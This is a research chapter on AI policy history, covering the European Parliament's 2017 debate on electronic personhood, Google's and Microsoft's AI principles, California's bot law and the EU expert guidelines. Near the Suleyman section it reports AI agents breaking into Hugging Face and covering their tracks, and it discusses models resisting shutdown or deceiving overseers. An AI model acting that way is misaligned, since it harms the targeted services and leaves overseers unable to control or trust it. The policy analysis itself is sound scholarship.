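Delvaux's draft suggested that the compensation fund might also carry out financial transactions "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, or receive payments for the robot's services. She also listed the legal categories into which robots might fall, including natural persons (the law's term for human beings), animals and objects.

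Members disagreed over the legal status of robots. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, asked to delete both recitals on it. Therese Comodini Cachia of Malta and Tadeusz Zwiefka of Poland would have kept only legal persons, objects or a new category as options. Schaake and van Miltenburg would have removed only animals. Kallas wanted to delete Frankenstein and superintelligence as subjects, but she thought it might become necessary to assess whether to create a new legal category for fully autonomous robots. An aversion to science fiction would not explain both of her positions.

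The adopted text keeps electronic personhood as an option but weakens it. It says robots might become electronic persons "in the long run", and it drops both the wording about specific rights and obligations and the list of categories. Members added that, for now at least, a human and not the machine must bear responsibility. Parliament asked the Commission to consider electronic personhood along with five other options, but did not vote to grant it.

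The committee had already received a strong argument against legal personality for robots. Nevejans (2016), a French legal scholar, made it in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee had commissioned. She argued that if a human acts for the electronic person, as directors act for a company, then the robot's personality adds complexity and achieves nothing. If no human does, the law must treat as an actor "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will". She thought insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. She also asked whether a farm robot might demand leave, or a care robot a salary, and attributed the idea of robot personality to novels and films.

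Her first objection, that legal personality for robots is unnecessary, seems stronger than her examples. Companies have legal personality without a right to holidays, and a legislature could give robots an equally limited status. But her examples are less far-fetched than they sound, because the draft provided for payments to robots.

In April 2018, 162 experts sent the Commission an open letter criticising Delvaux's report. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and came from a view of them that science fiction had distorted. According to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she replied that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences and explore the legal issues. She was right about the adopted text, though her own draft had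 mentioned specific rights.

In October 2020 the Parliament concluded in a resolution on civil liability for AI that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which the Parliament adopted in 2024, creates no such status.

The claim that public fears steered which risks institutions regulated does not fit this episode well. Delvaux came to the idea of electronic persons through a problem in liability law, and her critics blamed popular fiction for making machines seem more like people than they are. The dispute may have drawn attention away from other parts of the resolution, but the evidence does not show that it led anyone to focus on fairness.

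### The study on "Western fear of the robot"

Nevejans wrote more openly about public fear than anyone else involved in the resolution. Under the heading "Western fear of the robot", she advised the committee not to use the term "smart robot" because, she argued, Western culture has taught people to fear artificial creatures. She cited Greek and Hebrew tales, particularly that of the Golem, and the novels that reworked them to show humanity losing control of its creations. A law about smart robots, she warned, might heighten people's fears and hold back the industry, or disappoint buyers who expected human-like intelligence. She thought the fear of artificial creatures did not exist in East Asia, citing the Japanese comic *Astro Boy* and the Shinto belief that objects have souls.

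She then wrote that Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned about AI, and that the object of fear was now "rooted in reality". To alleviate the fear, she suggested a system for keeping control over robots and AI. Under this system, the proposed European agency might identify and regulate research that could endanger humanity, such as work on robots that copy themselves. She also wanted strict regulation of any research intended to make a robot conscious.

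This is nearly the opposite of the steering claim, because she expected the public to be afraid of humanlike robots and responded by proposing more control over dangerous research. Her proposed ethical principles cover bodily harm, the right to refuse care from a robot, privacy, emotional manipulation and equal access to robots, but not discrimination by automated decisions. The Parliament kept the term "smart robot" in the adopted text against her advice. It removed the reference to self-awareness and the phrase "robots' liability", both of which she had criticised, but members may have reached the same view independently, since she finished the study in the month when they were filing their amendments.

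Paula Boddington, who was working on codes of ethics for AI, criticised the passage in a post on the University of Oxford's website. She thought Nevejans had treated the myths as irrational fears that officials needed to calm, but accepted the same fears when famous scientists and technologists expressed them. This left it unclear whether the aim was to accommodate reasonable concerns or pander to an irrational public, and Boddington pointed out that the two would lead to quite different policies. She also noticed that Nevejans explained the Japanese stories through Shinto but gave no comparable background for the Western ones.

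Boddington drew on Genesis, in which God creates Adam and Eve with the freedom to act independently and they disobey. She argued that people who worry about robots have the same worry about a creation that can judge and act for itself, so their concern makes sense and officials need to address it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sponsored her work. Her argument shows that the fear is coherent, but an old story is not evidence of how likely a machine is to escape control. The argument does identify a weakness in Nevejans's passage. Nevejans recommended changing a word to reassure people and regulating research to protect them, without settling whether they had anything to fear.

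### What Europeans told the pollsters

Neither Nevejans's passage nor the resolution cites a survey of European attitudes to robots, although the EU had been running such surveys. Eurobarometer, its regular opinion survey, asked about robots in March 2012, December 2014 (with results in 2015) and March 2017. In the 2012 survey, more than two-thirds of respondents had a positive view of robots, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012). The share was 88% in Sweden and Denmark, while 44% of Greeks had a negative view. Many respondents worried that robots would steal jobs, and only 12% had ever used one.

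The 2012 interviewers also showed people two pictures, a machine working on a factory floor and a humanlike robot helping in the home, and asked how well each matched their idea of a robot. The factory machine matched better, averaging 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.87 for the humanlike robot, though most people evidently recognised both. When asked where they would ban robots, many respondents chose caring for people and education. Respondents were also very uncomfortable with a robot looking after their children or elderly parents.

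Two psychologists, Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, combined the three surveys, with 80,396 respondents from 27 countries. They built a score from 0 to 9 for people's general opinion of robots and used a similar scale for how comfortable people felt with particular uses:

| Average score (0 to 9) | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General opinion of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
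| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot performing surgery on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots caring for elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Opinion of robots stayed positive on average but fell, most sharply for robots at work. The overall fall was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the researchers note that experiments designed to change attitudes often achieve no more. Comfort with robotic surgery and driverless cars rose slightly, which we would not expect if a general dread of robots had been spreading. Gnambs and Appel suspected that news reports about job losses had caused the decline, but the surveys cannot establish this.

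The survey's wording may have made respondents more favourable. Interviewers first defined a robot as a machine that helps humans with everyday tasks, such as cleaning, factory work or rescuing people after disasters, so even respondents who associated robots with the Terminator heard about useful machines before answering. Gnambs and Appel also cite research finding that people usually imagine robots with strongly humanlike features, which is hard to reconcile with the answers about the two pictures. The "Western fear" might therefore exist in people's first associations without showing in these scores. Even if it does, Nevejans's contrast with Asia has little support. Gnambs and Appel found no conclusive evidence that the Japanese love robots, and in one study Australians were more positive than the Japanese.

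The fieldwork for the last survey took place in March 2017, a month after the Parliament voted, so only the first two could have informed the members. Members wrote that human contact is fundamental to care and that replacing people with robots could dehumanise it, which is close to what respondents to those two surveys had said. But on jobs, which people had worried about since 2012, members weakened the text. Delvaux had wanted companies to disclose how many smart robots they used and how much they saved in social security contributions by using them instead of staff. She had also asked governments to seriously consider a general basic income. The adopted text omits both requests and asks the Commission to monitor employment trends and analyse possible scenarios for social security.

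## Company principles: Google and Microsoft, 2018–2026

Google published only the final text of its AI principles, on 7 June 2018, but events in the previous two months suggest why it adopted them.

### Maven and Duplex

In April 2018, Google employees began signing a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. Managers had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the signatories replied that the military could easily use it to help do both. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 people signed, according to Digital Trends, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company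 would not renew the contract.

The employees objected to working on war, and Maven left the decisions to human analysts, so the revolt had little to do with machines that think like people. However, one senior scientist had worried about how people outside Google would react to the use of AI. In emails from September 2017, which The New York Times reported just before Greene's announcement, Fei-Fei Li of Google's cloud business urged colleagues to keep AI out of any publicity about the contract. She called weaponised AI perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and expected journalists to use it to damage Google. She was acting on what she presumed the public would think.

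The other controversy that spring did involve a humanlike machine. On 8 May, at Google's annual developer conference, Pichai played recordings of Duplex, a telephone system, booking a haircut and calling a restaurant. It said "um" and "mm-hmm" in the right places, and neither person who answered gave any sign of knowing that the caller was software. The audience cheered, but the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it horrifying that Google had added the hesitations to deceive the person on the other end. Within days, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

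### The principles of June 2018

Google's published text lists seven objectives. Pichai did not mention Maven or Duplex in it, so the last column of this table is partly guesswork.

| Objective | What Google promised | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Be socially beneficial | To go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | No single event |
| 2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | To seek to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly by race, gender, income, belief and similar traits | Earlier failures, such as the Google photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015 |
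| 3. Be built and tested for safety | To test some systems in constrained settings and monitor them in use | Google's existing research on AI safety |
| 4. Be accountable to people | Feedback, explanations and appeal, with "appropriate human direction and control" | Possibly Maven |
| 5. Incorporate privacy design principles | Notice, consent and control over the use of data | Possibly the EU's new data protection law, in force from 25 May |
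| 6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence | To work with others and share knowledge | No single event |
| 7. Be made available for uses that accord with these principles | To judge a use by its main purpose, its scale, how unique the technology is, and whether Google supplies a general tool or a custom one | Maven |

Google also ruled out four kinds of application: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

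There is a strong case that Maven influenced Google's principles. Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* presented them as the company's response to the conflict over military AI. The seventh objective also covers a point from that dispute, in which Google had defended itself by calling its contribution general-purpose software.

Android Police (2018) thought it more accurate to see Google's principles as an answer to questions that its co-founder Sergey Brin had raised in the 2017 founders' letter of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Brin had asked about jobs, fairness, manipulation and whether anyone could understand what AI systems were doing. Under safety, he mentioned science-fiction fears of sentient machines as well as the testing of self-driving cars. The principles left out sentient machines, but they also left out jobs and manipulation, so the omission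 doesn't have to reflect embarrassment about films. Both accounts could be right, since Brin's letter may have shaped the objectives and Maven the exclusions.

Google gave its staff less than they had asked for, excluding weapons but not all technology for war. It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven, because software that labels video doesn't obviously "directly facilitate injury to people". The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) criticized the principles for leaving too much "wiggle room" and pointed out that Google had built AI for the military before writing them.

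greentfrapp's blog post *Google's principles on AI* (2019) notes that Google published its AI principles a month after the Duplex demonstration, but apart from the date, nothing in the principles points to it. Google promised to explain what its systems do and to give notice about the use of data, but it did not promise that a machine would tell people it was a machine. It even listed "a digital assistant you can speak to naturally" among the benefits of AI.

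This case is nearly the opposite of the steering claim. The dispute closest to killer robots led Google to rule out certain dangerous uses of AI, while the dispute about a machine that passed for a person led to a promise about one product.

### California's bot law

California did write disclosure into law in 2018. The governor signed Senate Bill 1001 that September, and it took effect the following July. It bars anyone from using a bot to communicate online with a person in California while misleading them about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

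The law responded to machines that pass as people, but not to Duplex. Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill in February 2018, three months before Google demonstrated Duplex, when politicians were worried about fake social media accounts and their part in the 2016 presidential election. The legislators defined a bot as an automated online account, so the law doesn't seem to cover a program that telephones a hair salon, however human it sounds.

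Hertzberg's original bill included a general duty to label bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this would threaten anonymous speech, since people wrongly accused of being bots might have to prove they were human. Legislators narrowed the duty to sales and elections and dropped a requirement for platforms to investigate reports of unlabelled bots. The final law protects buyers and voters from fraud, but it doesn't protect a lonely person who mistakes a chatbot for a friend unless the chatbot is also selling something.

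### Microsoft's six principles

Microsoft's AI principles are older than Google's. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft first drafted principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018. They are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft set them out in January 2018 in a book called *The Future Computed*, so they could not have been a response to Maven or Duplex.

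Another humanlike machine, the chatbot Tay, may have influenced Microsoft's principles. Tay wrote like a teenager, and Microsoft withdrew it in March 2016 after users got it to post racist abuse within a day of its launch. If Tay did encourage the company to include fairness in its principles, a humanlike machine led to a fairness principle, as the steering claim predicts. But the problem was what Tay wrote about people, which anyone could recognise without fearing robots. In its 2025 report, Microsoft gave a commercial reason for its principles, that "people do not use technology they do not trust".

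Both companies' principles cover fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Microsoft made transparency a separate principle, while Google put explanations under accountability. The largest difference is that Google ruled out some uses of AI, while Microsoft's six principles ruled out none. Google adopted its exclusions after thousands of its employees protested against military contracts. Microsoft employees protested too, but in October 2018 the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that it would keep selling technology to the American armed forces.

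Fairness appears on both companies' lists of principles, although only Google had just been through a public row over a machine that sounded human, its Duplex phone assistant. This suggests that Google would have included fairness even without Duplex, but two companies are a small sample, and Google's managers could have read Microsoft's list.

Microsoft made explanation and disclosure separate goals in the 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that put its principles into practice. The principles themselves have changed little. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks company policies, shows only routine updates to Microsoft's responsible AI page on 2 September 2026 and no change to the core principles.

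### What Americans thought in the same week

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Google happened to publish its principles on the second day. Each respondent saw five problems drawn at random from a list of thirteen. They estimated the chance that each problem would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, then rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

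The averages below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. The last column lists the commitment in Google's text closest to each problem.

| Problem | Likelihood in the US | Importance | Nearest commitment by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 | Objective 5 |
| Cyber attacks that use AI | 66% | 2.59 | Weak: security practices (3), limits on abusive uses (7) |
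| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 | Exclusion of weapons |
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 | Exclusion of some surveillance |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 62% | 2.56 | Objective 3 |
| Value alignment: AI acting against its users' values | 60% | 2.55 | Objectives 3 and 4 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 2.54 | Objectives 2 and 4 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 2.53 | Weak: a promise to make accurate information available (1) |
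| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 2.53 | Objectives 2 and 4 |
| Accuracy of disease diagnosis | 60% | 2.52 | Objectives 3 and 4 |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 2.52 | None |
| Unemployment caused by automation | 62% | 2.50 | None, beyond weighing "social and economic factors" (1) |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% | 2.47 | Objective 3, with no mention of catastrophe |

Google made no specific commitments on unemployment or an arms race. It committed to little on cyber attacks and fake content, two problems that respondents rated as both likely and important. It named cybersecurity only as an area for more work with the military. Its pledge on accurate information covered what Google itself supplied, not what other people might fabricate with AI.

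The importance ratings are too close together to rank the problems with much confidence. Only 0.15 of a point separates the first from the last on a four-step scale, as is usual with closed lists. Zhang and Dafoe found that respondents' characteristics, such as age and programming experience, predicted the ratings better than the problem being rated did.

Subject to that caution, the failure of critical systems ranked last in importance and second to last in likelihood, just ahead of autonomous weapons. The questionnaire, reprinted in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, described accidents in military systems or infrastructure that some people feared could kill a tenth of humanity or more. Respondents rated this less important than the value alignment item, whose example was an AI system physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe attribute the lower rating to people thinking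 the catastrophe improbable. That is plausible, but the gap in likelihood was only about five points. Respondents may also have chosen "very important" for harms they could picture.

The same people who ranked catastrophe last expected more capable machines soon. Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent saw a 54% chance of it by 2028 and a 70% chance by 2038, much sooner than AI researchers predicted in surveys of the time. About 34% expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction, while about 26% expected it to be good. Support for developing it was lukewarm, with 31% in favour and 27%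 against.

Google's text does not mention more capable machines. Its closing section, "AI for the long term", is about accepting short-term trade-offs in its business. A sizeable minority of the public was worried about more capable machines, and Google's omission of them fits the steering claim. But the survey does not support the idea that robots in particular had frightened people. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether a statement said that AI, robots, or both required careful management, and between 81% and 84% agreed with each version. The thirteen problems did not include machines that pass for people, so the survey doesn't show whether Americans wanted Duplex to identify itself.

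The overlap between the two lists also cannot show that public opinion influenced Google. The company published its list before the fieldwork was over and seven months before the results came out. It could have had its own polls, but the resemblance has simpler explanations. Zhang and Dafoe chose the thirteen problems from an expert debate that included Google's researchers, so some overlap was inevitable. They also noted that the media were widely covering the four top-rated issues (privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and fake content) at the time, so Pichai and the respondents were reading the same news.

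Google made avoiding bias its second objective, but survey respondents ranked the two items on bias in the middle of the list, so public demand doesn't explain why the company gave bias its own objective. Public demand probably wasn't the source of the weapons pledge either. About 49% of respondents had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the American military to develop AI in the public interest, compared with 39% for Google and 44% for Microsoft. Respondents did rate autonomous weapons third in importance, so some of the public would have welcomed the pledge, but Google's employees had demanded it.

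### Google drops the exclusions

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad headings about bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It also removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the new version by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

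Google's new text kept clauses on avoiding unfair bias, human oversight, and respect for international law and human rights. Taken alone, the two versions fit the steering claim, because fairness outlasted a limit on dangerous uses. But Hassabis and Manyika gave strategic reasons for the change, and several competitors had already opened their models to military customers. Images of killer robots were at least as familiar as in 2018, yet they hadn't protected the pledge, and there is no sign that they caused its removal.

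On the day Google withdrew the list, including its promise about weapons, it also published a stricter version of its framework for severe risks from its most advanced models. The new version added rules on loss of control, including the risk that a model might deceive the people overseeing it.

### Suleyman and the machine that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and has run Microsoft's AI division since 2024. In August 2025 he published an essay about what he called seemingly conscious AI, systems that imitate consciousness so convincingly that people believe they are conscious. He considered the question of whether a machine could really be conscious a distraction. He argued that developers could soon produce the illusion, and that some users would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating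 Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* reported that he expected this to worsen delusions, deepen people's dependence on the software and divide society. He wanted companies to build AI for people without designing it to seem like a person.

Suleyman worried more about people sympathizing with a robot that wants rights than about people fearing one like the Terminator. The academics who drafted the British principles in 2010 had the same concern about charismatic robots. Acting on that concern is hard for a company that sells assistants. Two months after Suleyman's essay, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated character, Mico, whose face reacts during conversation. Suleyman could reply that giving an assistant a friendly face is different from having it claim to have feelings, but users may not make the same distinction.

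The 2025 essay was already relevant to human control of AI, since people who think an AI can suffer may defend its right not to be switched off. Later that year, in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman said he wanted to build advanced systems that would tend to be specialised, with limited autonomy, and would "keep humanity in control".

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. It intends the 37-page document to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). They must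 also treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they finished the task. The code states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for models. In 2017, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider electronic personhood for robots.

So Microsoft did put worries about humanlike AI and about control into one document. Two days later, in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Suleyman explained how he connects them. He wrote that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is already an immense challenge, and that controlling something that believes it may be conscious and have rights "may well be impossible". He was criticizing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses a constitution in training them that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman thinks this teaches Claude to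 expect freedoms and protections, and that a model with such expectations would act on them.

In 2025 he had treated the question of machine consciousness as a distraction, but he now took a harder position and called AI systems "internally hollow". His practical argument doesn't need that claim, because a model that expects rights might resist its operators whether or not it feels anything. The difficulty of controlling a model also wouldn't show that it had no feelings. A company that sells AI has a commercial interest in models that can't hold rights.

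It is less certain that believing itself conscious would make a model hard to control. BNN Bloomberg reported that Suleyman called a July 2026 hack a warning shot. About 700 OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. He cited the hack as a reason for laboratories to coordinate on control, not as a case of machines demanding rights. If agents can behave like that without demanding rights, a rule that models must accept shutdown is needed whatever they believe about themselves, and the hack explains the rule's urgency better than any fear of humanlike machines does.

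The two parts of the code still reinforce each other in Suleyman's reasoning, because the more he worried about machines that resemble people, the more he wanted firm human control over them. This runs opposite to the steering claim. It again relies on presumed public opinion, although Microsoft did take public comments for six weeks, including on whether AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state.

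## The European Commission's expert guidelines and the AI Act, 2018–2024

In June 2018, the same month Google published its principles, the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to advise it on AI. The group's first job was to write ethics guidelines, and it published a draft on 18 December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019. The draft received more than 500 public comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines were not legally binding, but the recitals of the AI Act, which is binding, refer to them.

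One of the 52 members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for a March 2019 event at the European Parliament, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, an article that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta added the trade associations to the companies and counted 26, half the group. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group.

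The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) took its five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, operate transparently) from AI4People, a project that had compared existing lists of principles. Four of the five came originally from medical ethics. The draft also based its approach on the rights in the EU's treaties and Charter, including non-discrimination. Medical ethics and existing law are therefore enough to explain why the draft included fairness, without public fear of robots.

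### What changed between the drafts

The draft ended its chapter on principles with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems not identified as AI, governments scoring their citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". Members told readers they had not agreed on how worrying these were and asked for views.

The expert group described the longer-term concerns as highly controversial even among its own members. It wrote that the scenarios might be very unlikely but the harm could be very great, and gave three examples. Artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering in machines, and some systems might then need rights. An artificial moral agent, a system that reaches its own moral judgments and acts on them, could take responsibility away from humans. A general AI that designed ever more powerful successors might lose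 its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that goals survive such a process. The group proposed devoting resources to reducing the uncertainty.

Of the three, only the self-improving system is mainly a loss-of-control risk. The worry about conscious machines is that people might have obligations to them. Because one short passage covered both, anyone who found talk of conscious machines absurd had a reason to strike out the warning about control as well.

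In the final version, the group kept the heading and a short paragraph but moved them to the back of the document, behind the checklist for developers. It put the examples in a footnote, noting that some members thought them possible long-term concerns while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". It dropped the explanations about suffering, rights and drifting goals, and asked for regular assessments instead of resources. Klöver and Fanta overstated slightly when they reported that the section had disappeared completely, but the final text does not explain why anyone had been worried.

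The "red lines" were meant to be things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. According to Klöver and Fanta, they ran several workshops and produced research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that operates in disguise. In an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger added AI that people can no longer understand and control. The final text contains neither the term "red lines" nor the term "non-negotiable".

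The published draft already used the heading "critical concerns", so whoever objected to red lines had won at least part of the argument before it was released. The prohibition was gone, but the weapons, scoring and facial recognition all stayed in the document as subjects of concern.

The draft's passage on covert AI was the most successful. The group wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and that developers must ensure this. Otherwise, it warned, those who control AI could manipulate others on an unprecedented scale. The group also thought that androids, robots built to look as human as possible, might change how we see human beings. It wrote that confusing androids with humans could lead to attachment, undue influence, or a lower value placed on being human.

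The final version no longer describes androids as covert AI systems, but it keeps the warning about attachment and the call for careful ethical assessment of humanlike robots. It also places disclosure alongside explanation under transparency, one of the guidelines' seven requirements. These provisions clearly reflect a fear of humanlike machines. The draft's passage on androids cites a paper on virtual reality that Metzinger co-wrote, so the group seems to have kept his worry about machines that look human while cutting back his worry about machines that might be conscious.

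### Industry, or the philosophers?

Metzinger blamed industry. His slides define "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In the article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. He thought "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, and that the phrase served mainly to make an investment strategy look good.

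Metzinger's account of the red lines has some support. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had played down the risks. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In a statement on the day of publication, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) said the members had worked hard to find consensus. Pachl and Metzinger both lost the argument and so had reason to blame the winners, but they came from different parts of the group and describe the same thing. Companies that sell facial recognition or scoring software would also have had an obvious motive to oppose red lines.

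Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw from the group if the passage on longer-term concerns stayed in. Floridi is a philosopher who was then at Oxford. The Good Robot's *Virginia Dignum on Engineers, Values and Giving the Public A Voice* (2022) introduces Dignum as a professor of computing science, though she is often called an ethicist. Both had helped to write the AI4People report that supplied the group's principles. Klöver and Fanta's account of the threat comes from interviews with members, and neither Floridi nor Dignum seems to have described it publicly.

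Floridi had published his opinion of the subject before the group existed, however. Early in 2016, he assured *Financial Times* readers in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* that "No AI Godzilla will enslave us" and asked them to focus on the real challenges. That May, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he called true AI utterly implausible. He made his fullest argument after the guidelines, in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022).

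He began there with the fear of monsters, "such as a Golem or a Frankenstein", and treated worry about superintelligence as a computerised form of that fear, with Skynet as the modern monster. He agreed that we would be in trouble if an ultraintelligent machine appeared, but said the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He argued that saying such a machine "could" appear means only that the idea involves no contradiction, and that a steeply rising curve may still flatten out. He also argued that people who worry about these scenarios neglect poverty, disease and climate change, which in his view made the whole subject "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible".

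This contradicts the December draft, which argued that a small chance of enormous harm justifies some research. Floridi replied that, on this logic, you should carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire. A tiny chance is worth studying only if there is some evidence for it, so the disagreement is over whether anything in present technology makes the danger even remotely plausible. Much of Floridi's case depended on his view that current and foreseeable systems had the intelligence of an abacus, a comparison that has aged badly.

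His essay also comes closer than anything else in the cases so far to explaining the mechanism behind the steering claim. He traced a concern about control to old stories about artificial creatures and asked people to attend to present harms instead. If he did threaten to leave over the passage, "dismissed as science fiction" is a fair description of his motive. Dignum's view is less well documented, but she made a milder version of the same point in an article on AI ethics from the same period, where she contrasted a machine that plots to rule the world with the AI that was already improving daily life.

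Floridi's Google connections complicate this a little. Google named him to an advisory board in March 2019, which it dissolved within days, and he acknowledged research funding from Google Europe among other sources. But companies had no obvious commercial reason to care about a speculative paragraph on conscious machines, and certainly less reason than they had to care about facial recognition. People without ties to industry also shared the doubt. AlgorithmWatch, which published the charge that industry had weakened the guidelines, later expressed a similar view of priorities. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they take long-term risks seriously but that superintelligence receives outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

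The other side had an advocate outside the group, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he wrote that he and Metzinger had prepared some text together towards the end of the process, but none of it reached the final version. He quoted with approval Metzinger's verdict that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed", and endorsed the charge that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time. His account is good evidence that people were still trying to save the passage in 2019, but he was not a member of the group and could not have seen for himself who opposed it.

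The evidence suggests that industry members removed the red lines and that sceptical academics were behind the changes to the long-term passage. Metzinger does not separate the two in his complaint. The distinction matters for the steering claim because one of his red lines covered the risk at issue in that claim, AI that people can no longer control. If industry members removed that red line along with the rest, they did so because they disliked prohibitions, not because of *The Terminator*.

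Fairness did not gain from the cut either, since non-discrimination was already among the draft's ten requirements. In the final version, the group reduced the ten to seven and put "human agency and oversight" first. This requirement concerns everyday control, such as a person being able to overrule a system's decision, rather than the survival of humanity. But the group would probably not have put it first if it had wanted to avoid the subject of human control.

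If the guidelines were ethics washing as Metzinger defined it, they would also have delayed law or replaced it. They did not replace it. Later in 2019 the same experts delivered 33 recommendations on policy and investment, including a ban on mass scoring of individuals and a requirement that AI identify itself. In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, a commentary published that May, Floridi had expected the guidelines to inform legislation, and they did. Whether they delayed it is harder to judge. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines on time, and they thought the pause suited DIGITALEUROPE and its member companies well. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021.

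### What Europeans thought at the time

In the Eurobarometer survey of March 2017, 88% of respondents agreed that robots and AI require careful management, and 72% thought that they steal people's jobs. These results were available when the experts met, but the draft's five critical concerns did not include unemployment. This suggests that the experts did not take their list from the polls.

In late 2019 another Eurobarometer survey on AI asked which outcomes worried people. The options included discrimination, for instance in recruitment or lending, and uncertainty over who is responsible when, for example, a self-driving car causes an accident. The responses cannot have influenced the guidelines, which had been published in April. The guidelines more likely influenced the survey, since it belongs to the Commission, which had just spent a year hearing about discrimination and accountability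 from its own experts. The survey also doesn't prove that the public demanded fairness, because respondents were choosing from a list written for them.

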